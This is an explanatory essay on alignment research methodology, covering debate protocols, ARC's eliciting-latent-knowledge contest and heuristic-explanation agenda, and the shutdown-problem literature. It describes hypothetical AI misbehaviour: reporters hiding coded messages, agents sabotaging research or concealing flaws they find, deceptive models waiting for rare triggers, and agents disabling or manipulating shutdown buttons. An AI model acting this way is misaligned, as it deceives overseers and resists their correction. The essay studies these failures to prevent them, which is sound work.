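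Barnes praised the new proof but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, where the problem is to tell dishonest obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then lose the honest ones too.

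Her first hope was that the problem might be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because models usually have a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thought the second possibility had clear exceptions, such as a model that learns to translate a language without any translated examples. Such a model may know what a sentence means but have no short argument to prove it. Her other hope was for a protocol that recognizes when debaters could find a flaw if there were one. She added that even this wouldn't fully solve ELK, because models may know things for which no human-understandable argument exists.

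The theorem also assumes that Bob can use whatever Alice knows. One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the paper models two players with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one language model. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could make arguments that Bob had no defence against. In the 1,000-step example, an Alice who knew where the flaw was could steer the debate away from it and make a small gain every time.

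Training also has to find the right Bob. To prove that one exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with uniform probabilities and repeatedly correct them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. They show that this takes few enough corrections for Bob to remain fairly small. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so no one can run the procedure to find him. This gap counts against the builder, and it resembles one left by Farquhar and colleagues, who proved that misleading probes exist but not that training finds them.

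Even if every condition holds, the result holds only on average across questions. Alice could still be wrong on a small share of them, and those could be the most important ones. This standard is weaker than ARC's worst-case standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think an average-case analysis is unavoidable here, but they haven't proved it.

Other objections concern the human judge. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, posed a hypothetical in which people always find positive-sounding claims more probable. Because Alice chooses the wording of the subclaims, she could make the human's judgements inconsistent, and Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the human or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue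 and could make debate unsafe even if training worked perfectly. He was particularly worried about using debate to supervise automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) addresses the same concern. Its prompts for AI debaters use one plan to fix the evidence and conclusion and another to control the style. This makes it possible to separate the effect of presentation from the effect of the facts.

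*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what an argument for deploying a debate-trained system would need beyond the theorems. It uses the example of an AI research agent that might sabotage work inside an AI company, for instance by producing false results. The company would have to show that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays about as honest once deployed, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the second claim. The fourth matters because the guarantee allows occasional wrong answers, and a single act of sabotage might cause serious harm.

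Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this sketch "has a lot more holes to fill." For example, debaters might hide information in the subclaims they write. Breakers therefore still have to imagine failures that the formal model leaves out, since a proof checker can help only with failures inside the model. The acknowledgements of the 2025 paper thank the proof checker Lean for rejecting an author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

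Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, report the first complete test of the prover–estimator protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They used long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they still present the result as a case of misaligned incentives. The result counts against assuming that ordinary training will produce players close to their best strategies, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which describes such players.

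Earlier experiments with language models had shown some signs that debate helps judges, but Irving thought most work since 2018 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, who works with him on debate, suggested a test in which the debaters can read a textbook's proof and the judge can't. The debaters argue about whether the book uses a particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to explain what makes a proof natural, and it isn't clear what independent evidence for that would look like. Barnes wanted experiments that use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and that test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

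## When the search should stop

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments. Researchers kept looking, and protocols that block them appeared in 2023 and 2025. In 2020, no one could have used the rules of the builder–breaker game to decide whether to continue. The rules also don't specify when a failure story is good enough to end a round, or when researchers should give up the method.

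### When a story ends a round

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to go back to designing algorithms. Shah had in mind iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help humans evaluate plans. As he remembered it, people had suggested around 2016 that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the humans knew only one of them. Christiano later published what Shah considered a clearer, more general form of the same objection and started work on a different algorithm, and Shah asked what had changed.

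Christiano answered that he treats a story of how a proposal could fail as "basically plausible until proven implausible," which he called a pretty low bar. By that standard, amplification had failed almost from the start. He thought he might briefly have had no such story halfway through writing an early post about amplification, but he had one by the time he finished.

He kept working on it because he expected to repair it. In 2016 he thought the learning could happen inside the tree of assistants, with each one studying part of the data and passing on a summary. He later concluded that the summaries would be too large for a model to memorize and too much work to recompute for every question. Until mid-2017 he found it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental extra ingredients. He says his views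 changed so slowly in large part because he had moved to applied work. He also saw no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. So although a low bar ends a round quickly, the builder still has to decide whether to repair the proposal or drop it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* shows how contrived an acceptable counterexample can be. One proposal was to detect hidden tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering. If an AI fakes the camera's picture, a slightly different sequence of actions might put something absurd on the screen, and people could then distrust every similar sequence. In Christiano's counterexample, the AI first installs a device that cuts the power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. Changing any one of those actions disables the AI, so no similar sequence produces visible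 tampering.

He calls this example extreme and adds a milder one, in which the environment is so chaotic that a small early change rules out later steps. He claims only that such failures are possible, and he thinks the builder must prove they aren't. He says that finding the most probable failures and estimating their probability would also be interesting, but he doesn't attempt it.

This burden of proof does little harm while the builder has other ideas to try. Once Christiano runs out of algorithms, he goes back over the failure stories and may add an assumption about the world that rules some of them out. So in practice, he scrutinizes these stories more closely late in the search than early on.

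### Five standards for a finished proposal

A commenter on the same post listed five standards that a builder might have to meet before stopping work on a proposal.

| Standard | The builder stops when |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | Someone can tell a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical case | People have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
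| Worst case | People have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | People have tried hard and can't think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | There is also a written argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter expected many AI labs to settle for naive alignment, but expected labs with large, respected safety teams to aim for the typical case. The list put Christiano at the worst case and, more tentatively, MIRI at the security mindset.

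Christiano didn't see much difference between the worst case and ordinary paranoia. He expected the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible over time. He wanted to continue until it was obviously completely implausible, so he saw no need to draw a firm line. He saw the written argument as a more distant stopping point. The more distant the stopping point, the more he expected experiments to replace this kind of theory.

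Whether a line of work is finished can depend on the standard chosen. ARC's first strategy, training a reporter on easy questions, failed the worst-case standard in one round. Mallen and colleagues' later experiments with quirky models give some reason to think it could meet the typical-case standard, at least for models like theirs. A builder who accepted that standard might have stopped theorizing after one round and started collecting data.

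### What 197 proposals added

In early 2022, ARC ran a contest that paid other people to continue its search. Entries had to handle ARC's list of counterexamples, which described a world with nine troublesome features. These features came from the 2021 report and a later post, which added, for example, undetectable tampering that doesn't resemble any detectable tampering.

A strategy that ARC could defeat only by adding a tenth feature earned at least $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break. ARC told entrants that better data alone probably wouldn't solve the problem, and that it was most interested in penalties that depend on a model's internal structure.

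*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that by mid-January the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. About one entry in six therefore forced the breaker to assume something new, though ARC acknowledges making many fuzzy judgment calls and being slightly stricter in one half of the contest than in the other.

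The most popular prizewinning idea, to train a reporter that is useful to another AI, grew out of a simpler one. Unlike the human simulator, the direct translator can give different answers about two situations with identical footage, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker replied with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks one of the situations that a human would consider consistent with the footage and describes that, so its answers vary independently of what happened to the diamond.

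Rewarding useful answers was meant to exclude this reporter. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward if the answers help. If the second AI has limited computing power, it can't do much with randomly scrambled answers.

But a reporter can hide messages in its answers by varying how it phrases them, or by answering arbitrarily when humans are unsure and using the pattern as a code. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no questions that humans can't settle, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. The true answers carry only about 9.4 bits of information in total, because most of them are predictable. A code in which "yes" and "no" are equally likely carries 20 bits, so the dishonest reporter is more useful to the second AI. ARC thought such codes would be available in practically any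 world, and gave only an honourable mention to proposals that failed this way.

Entrants repaired the idea by limiting the possible answers and checking them for consistency. To defeat these versions, the breaker needed facts that the other answers don't constrain, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can avoid irrelevant questions, but when people suspect tampering, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether the tampering happened. A reporter might use its answer to that question as part of a code. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently in general. It called the claim that one sometimes could "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world," so it awarded prizes.

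Sam Marks won a prize for requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. On the tenth attempt, the screen takes 1/512 of a second and goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts but present on the tenth. A penalty on large changes in the answer after small changes in the world would count against the human simulator.

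The builder then has to define a small change in the world. The simplest definition is a small change in the predictor's internal state, but the predictor might describe the world in sentences, and inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly while reversing its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump, while a human simulator's could change more smoothly. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because a gradual change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where the ball is a few seconds later. ARC couldn't find a definition that made the direct translator reliably smoother than the human simulator.

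ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered. It said it had underestimated how much they would converge. This might mean that few approaches were left to find. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If ARC had thought of 20 approaches, and entrants working independently had thought of 15, including 12 of ARC's, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, of which ARC and the entrants together would already know 23.

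These numbers are invented, and the entrants didn't work independently. They had studied the same report, with the same test case and the same advice about where to look, so their proposals were likely to overlap even if many other approaches exist. The overlap is good evidence that more people with the same introduction to the problem would add little, but much weaker evidence that no other approach exists.

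### From reporters to explanations

Christiano and colleagues had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, when Christiano expected to know whether to wind down the theoretical work. By then, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had neither solved eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) nor wound down the theoretical work. It had defeated another set of proposals and published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which poses a new open problem that ARC called "currently central to our approach" to ELK.

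The new problem continued the approach that had most interested ARC in 2021, examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. That required an account of what counts as a reason, so ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from reasonable but unproven assumptions. The standard example is to presume that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection.

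ARC hoped to use such explanations for anomaly detection. In the SmartVault, the camera usually shows the diamond because a diamond is in front of it. If a plan leads to the same picture for another reason, a detector that used the usual explanation could raise an alarm, even if no human could follow the plan. The detector wouldn't need to translate the predictor's whole world model into human concepts.

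In June 2026, Michael Winer wrote in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He couldn't say how it would work, didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, and reported that the work had mostly been set aside for the time being.

Most of the progress was on the narrower question of how to estimate a neural network's average behaviour without running it on samples. ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests, then train the model to reduce that estimate. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reported that methods that examine a model's internals could beat naive sampling at estimating rare outcomes. ARC then moved to simpler networks and to a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. In its average-case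 version, the conjecture is that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that type.

ARC has no full definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Winer illustrates this by scoring each number below 2<sup>30</sup> as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, then estimating the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, a total of 40. A sampler assumes that the other billion numbers look similar, so it divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the argument that the scores should balance and has no reason to treat one number's score as evidence about another's, so it divides 40 by 2<sup>30</sup> and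 estimates about 0.00000004.

The mechanistic estimate relies on the unproven assumption that the scores are unrelated. ARC claims that whenever such an assumption fails, someone could find a better heuristic argument that explains why.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies the approach to untrained multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, variance and further statistics of each layer's output in turn. For wide networks, this is substantially more efficient than sampling, in theory and in experiments. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on the method's estimates.

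A trained network is harder because training has given it structure that a random one lacks. Winer wants to detect that structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator as advice. ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of this. Winer writes that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

### Disputes about the new agenda

One ARC researcher wrote that in 2025 the Alignment Research Center made conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace they had seen since first interning there in 2022. Other people doubt that the progress leads to a solution. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until early 2025, set out his objections in a three-part series that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. According to *ARC's research agenda*, he gives the full plan a probability of success close to zero. That post is a weak source,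 since LessWrong rejected it under a rule against machine-written text, but its summary of his objections makes clear that they work much like a breaker's counterexamples:

- Some facts may have no explanation to find. A language model learns that "Obama" follows "Barack", and a search for explanations could waste its effort on such facts or miss deceptive behaviour while trying to ignore them.
- An anomaly detector has to distinguish tampering from an honest response to a new situation. A model that was deceptive throughout training might never act for an unusual reason, so nothing would look anomalous.
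- A model could wait for an extremely rare signal before misbehaving, such as the correct factors of RSA-2048. The probability of catastrophe would then be too small for any practical threshold.

A reply to Matolcsi's post compares the search for explanations with ordinary training. Gradient descent often manages the trade-off between memorizing separate facts, such as that apples fall and that pears fall, and compressing them into a theory. It does so even though someone could object that a network lacks room for all the facts and has no clear rule for when to compress them. A suitable loss function might manage the same trade-off for explanations. The analogy makes this hope more reasonable, but it doesn't show what the loss function would be.

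Another critic, commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious programme. The critic proposed improving and testing the assumptions people make when they analyse a model, rather than trying to found a universal theory of interpretability. According to the reply, this was probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began.

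Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

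In 2021 he thought there was about an even chance of finding an algorithm that would let people use something like deep learning without catastrophe. The two estimates concern different goals, and the later one has to account for a deadline, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much hope he lost. But the 2021 search didn't produce the result he had thought possible within a year, and he still considers the work that replaced it a long shot.

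### A search that has to end

ARC's search changed direction in 2022 without ending. Counterexample-guided synthesis, the program-writing technique that a commenter compared to Christiano's routine, does end under suitable conditions. For example, a carpenter might have to choose the height of a shelf so that every box in a storeroom fits under it. The height can be any whole number of centimetres up to 50, and the tallest boxes measure 20, 31 and 44.

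1. The carpenter proposes 10, and an assistant finds the 20 cm box.
2. The carpenter proposes 20, which fits that box, and the assistant finds the 31 cm box.
3. The carpenter proposes 31, and the assistant finds the 44 cm box.
4. The carpenter proposes 44, and the assistant finds no box that doesn't fit.

The carpenter can never propose the same height twice, because each new proposal has to fit all the boxes found so far. With 50 possible heights, there can be at most 50 proposals. If the limit were 40 cm, the search would also end, because no permitted height would fit the 44 cm box and the carpenter would know the task is impossible.

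This guarantee requires a finite set of candidates and a complete checker, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists. If shelves and boxes could be any height, the carpenter and assistant might continue forever. If the assistant overlooked the 44 cm box, they would stop with the shelf at 31 cm, which is too low.

In alignment, nobody has a complete checker, and there are too many candidates to try them all. Even if every training algorithm had to fit in 1,000 bytes of code, there would be 2<sup>8000</sup> possible files, a number with more than 2,400 digits. So a builder who runs out of ideas hasn't shown that every candidate fails.

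The lack of a complete checker is the more serious problem, because it would remain even if somebody reduced the candidates to a short list. With a complete checker, researchers could trust any proposal that passed, though they might never find one that did. With neither a short list nor a complete checker, researchers have to choose when to stop.

### Signs that a line is exhausted

One sign that the search should stop is that counterexamples keep having the same structure, as they did in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first three rounds. A similar pattern appeared in the contest, where ARC answered several kinds of entry by supposing that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge, and then slightly modifying the human simulator. This worked against entries that rewarded varied answers, hid parts of the input or looked for a resemblance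 between the reporter and a model of human behaviour.

For the last kind, the modification was obfuscation, rewriting a program so that nobody can tell from its code how it works. An obfuscated human simulator wouldn't resemble a model of human behaviour, and adapting it to predict people could be harder than training a new model. The same counterexample defeated proposals to penalize reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors.

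When this happens, another variation is unlikely to help. The builder has to change a feature that all the variations share, or argue against the assumption behind the counterexamples. This can be productive. For example, Winer says obfuscation would make analysing a finished network hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch the network during training, before any structure can be hidden.

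Similar counterexamples to successive proposals don't show that the goal is out of reach. Debate did better against obfuscated arguments once Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the opponent's task. Counterexamples may also look alike because one breaker keeps using a familiar story. Asking a breaker with a different background to attack the next proposal would help show whether this is the reason.

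Another sign is that the breaker needs ever stronger assumptions. ARC's prize rule rewarded proposals that forced this. The first counterexample to the reporter that was useful to another AI relied on simple codes, which are almost always available. The next one needed codes hidden in facts that the footage leaves open. A builder who loses both rounds has still made failure depend on more conditions.

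In Demski's probabilistic version of the game, the builder can stop searching and start testing the proposal once the remaining failures require a combination of conditions that seems unlikely enough. Under ARC's worst-case standard, that unlikelihood wouldn't justify stopping. The strength of an assumption is also easy to misjudge. It can sound stronger simply because the breaker has described it in more detail, and nobody has a scale for comparing "arbitrarily large predictor" with "some facts are unconstrained by the footage". The lack of a scale may be one reason the decisions of ARC's judges were fuzzy.

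The clearest reason to stop arguing is that the disagreement now depends on something measurable. If two people disagree about whether a mechanistic estimator beats sampling on a random network, they can compare the errors of both methods for the same amount of computation. In the 2022 contest, a judge had to decide whether a story was plausible and whether its assumption was new, whereas entrants in the contest with AIcrowd can improve on a known method.

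But answering a measurable question doesn't necessarily answer the original one. An untrained network contains no information about diamonds, so a better estimate of its average output doesn't show that anyone can detect a lie. The link to ELK depends on ARC's unfinished work on trained networks and real data. For real data, Winer is willing to learn from samples because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimized to fool people. *ARC's research agenda* objects that other AI systems increasingly write the inputs that a deployed model receives. This objection is plausible, and measurements on random networks can't resolve it.

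These signs are more useful if researchers name them in advance, since it is easy to explain a failure away afterwards. Winer named a red flag but set no date for it. Christiano was more specific in *Returning to ARC*, where he called the agenda a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thought that, if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. It would also help to say which results would count as failure. ARC's earlier deadline passed without ending the theoretical work, because a new problem had replaced the old one.

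Deciding whether to stop the whole method also requires comparing it with the alternatives. Christiano continues with a 10% chance of success because he thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and wants another approach ready if they do. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk by about 2%, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and considers that better than most other uses of the same resources.

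He doesn't think most researchers should do the same. He now believes he underrated scientific understanding in 2016. He thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort going to the most promising fundamentally new methods. On these estimates, a small group should continue the theoretical search even though it will probably fail, and should stop if its members could reduce the risk more elsewhere. Someone who accepted Matolcsi's odds for the agenda would stop now.

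### AI systems as breakers

AI systems could make counterexamples much easier to find. Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC has been hiring an engineer to speed this up. In 2026 this automation mostly meant researchers working with extensive AI assistance. He is less confident about conceptual research. He expects a period when AI accelerates everything to some extent but can't replace human researchers. During that period, AI systems' conceptual work may remain "slop" optimized for short-term performance. Even good AI solutions may be too hard for people to understand and trust in the time available.

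An AI breaker that produces many counterexamples helps most when a program can check them. If it claims that an estimator fails on a particular network, anyone can run the network and compare its output with the estimate. But somebody has to judge whether a story about a reporter that hides codes in its answers is plausible. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 such stories a day, ten of them are both new and sound, and a researcher needs half an hour to judge each story. Judging all 1,000 to find those ten would take 500 hours. Another AI could do the judging, but Shah doubted that he could reproduce Christiano's judgments, so it isn't obvious what standard researchers would train that AI to meet.

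Christiano's low bar is also harder to use when a breaker can produce counterexamples with little effort. If every failure story counts as plausible until someone proves otherwise, an AI that can always produce another story will keep the builder from ever finishing. Researchers would need an equally easy way to find contradictions in the stories, or they would have to start asking how probable each failure is.

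An AI's failure to find a counterexample is harder to interpret. Repeated searches by one system are unlikely to be independent, and the system might conceal what it finds. Suppose a proposal has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and an AI finds 95% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5%. If there is also a 20% chance that the AI would hide any flaw it found, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 19%, and further searches by the same AI can't reduce it below about 17%.

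People can check a counterexample that an untrusted AI reports if they can follow it. They can't check in the same way whether it knows of a flaw it hasn't mentioned, and finding that out is itself a case of ELK. Christiano also worries about false alarms, because people might be unable to tell whether a threat their AI assistants report is real.

Researchers could reduce these problems by using several AI systems with different training. They could also plant known flaws in proposals and count how many each system reports. This would let them estimate how often a breaker finds a flaw when there is one. Nobody has such an estimate for human breakers. The estimate would be too high if the planted flaws were easier to find than natural ones, or if a system recognized the test and reported only the flaws it expected people to know about.

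## How planned sequences differ from those that arise in the literature

ARC ran its own search, so it could decide when to change direction. In most cascades, nobody can do this. One researcher publishes a proposal, another publishes a case in which it fails, and someone else publishes a repair, though none of them has agreed to follow the builder–breaker method. One example is the series of attempts to define an AI agent that lets people shut it down, which began by 2010 and was still going on in 2026.

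### An agent indifferent to its off switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with uncertain motivations and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

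Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a mathematical version of this idea. They start with two utility functions, which assign scores to outcomes. *U*<sub>N</sub> is the programmers' first attempt to specify what they want, and *U*<sub>S</sub> rewards shutting down. A combined function *U* should meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
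2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes *U*<sub>N</sub>.

The agent in their model acts once, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. The simplest combination uses *U*<sub>S</sub> after a press and *U*<sub>N</sub> otherwise. Soares and colleagues proved that this fails if the reward for shutting down is too low or too high. In an invented example, continuing is worth 100, shutting down is worth 60, and the chance of a press is 50%, so the agent expects 80. If it can disable the button by giving up 5, it will, because it then expects 95. If shutting down were worth 160, the agent would try to get someone to press the button.

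Utility indifference adds a correction *f* to the value of shutting down, which depends on the agent's first action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*].

In the example, *f* is 40, so the agent expects 100 whether or not someone presses the button, and disabling the button would only lower that by 5. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent still shuts down after a press and never gives up any *U*<sub>N</sub> merely to change the chance of a press.

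They then found a counterexample to their own construction. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy building machinery, and making the machines obey shutdown commands would take slightly more work. Leaving this feature out may be terrible according to *U*<sub>S</sub>, but *f* rises to make up for any such loss. The agent therefore won't do the extra work, however little it is, which violates the fourth condition.

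The other counterexample uses a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. But the agent evaluates its actions as if nobody will press the button, so it can raise its expected payoff by building a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10. It builds the arm, which violates the third condition.

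Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the coin case. The machinery case looked harder, because the compensation that causes the problem is central to utility indifference. They suggested that a solution might have to give up utility maximization.

### A robot that doesn't know what the human wants

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) kept utility maximization but dropped the premise that the agent knows its utility function. Their robot tries to maximize a human's utility but is uncertain what the human's utility function is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait for the human to switch it off or let it continue.

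Let *U* now be the plan's value to the human, with 0 for being switched off, and let *π*(*U*) be the probability that she allows it. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

If the human allows exactly the plans that are good for her, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Suppose the robot gives a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human blocks the plan if it is bad, so Δ is 4.

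The result depends on the human's judgement. In this example, the robot does better to bypass a human who makes the wrong decision more than 40% of the time. If it were 99% sure that the plan was good, it would bypass anyone who erred more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that

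Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| *P*(*C*),

where *π*′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow a plan as its value rises, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) later confirmed the role of uncertainty in a version where the human first signals her preferences. If her rationality is limited, a robot that isn't uncertain will disable the switch.

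Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, challenged the premise that the robot is uncertain about the right things. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's counterexample, a risky action is worth 2 − 52*θ* to the human and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows whether *θ* is 0 or 1, and the robot considers the two equally likely. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52*θ*. It then expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the human says about *θ* can make it choose the safe action.

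When *θ* is 1, which happens in 5% of cases, the faulty robot does serious harm and the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and since no case is worth more than 2, the average must be negative. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the wrong formula gives the robot no reason to obey.

Carey then tried several patches in the same game:

- Programmers can make the robot obey automatically. This raises the average to 0.9, but fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works.
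- They can give it a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when it is working properly, and produces nothing.
- They can apply a simple form of utility indifference. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something, but not if it gains even slightly by using the switch's parts for something else.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem assumes a correct model, so these counterexamples don't contradict it. They show that the theorem offers little protection against the programming errors an off switch is supposed to guard against. Carey wanted a small, separately verified module that would shut the system down despite large errors elsewhere, and thought CIRL could probably describe such a system.

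### From counterexamples to a theorem about agents

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved results about a broad class of agents rather than one way of combining utility functions. In his basic situation, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions behind the main theorem:

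- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, it likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
- It likes a gamble at least as much when the better prize becomes more likely.
- Moving probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent makes no difference to it.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
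- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. The abstract of an online version of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

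Thornley used the theorem to look for a premise to give up. The theorem applies only when the agent prefers one of the two outcomes. Perfect indifference between them would avoid the theorem, but it is fragile. Suppose an agent is indifferent between running for two steps and getting one coin, and running for five steps and getting three. If the longer run offers a fourth coin, the agent will prefer the longer run. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between the two runs and still lack one after the fourth coin is added. In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley therefore proposed training agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown.

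He later called this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It isn't enough by itself, since an agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths might still pay to delay its shutdown. Thornley's original proposal therefore added a principle called Timestep Dominance. Roughly, the agent doesn't choose an option that is worse than another for some trajectory lengths and better for none. The principle rules out paying a coin to disable the button, since the agent would have one coin fewer at every length. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) derived a similar principle from POST and other conditions.

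Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned the idea into a training method. It gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this work in reinforcement learning agents and language models. Thorstad reports that in their small grid worlds, where agents collect coins, the trained agents came close to the maximum on two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

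Neutrality = −Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *P*(*l*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*l*).

With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a trajectory of the same length.

### Requests, costs and other replies

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out requests. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down would give an artificial agent evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that cares about human preferences would also distinguish between obeying such a request and tampering with a button after receiving it, so the last of the six assumptions would fail.

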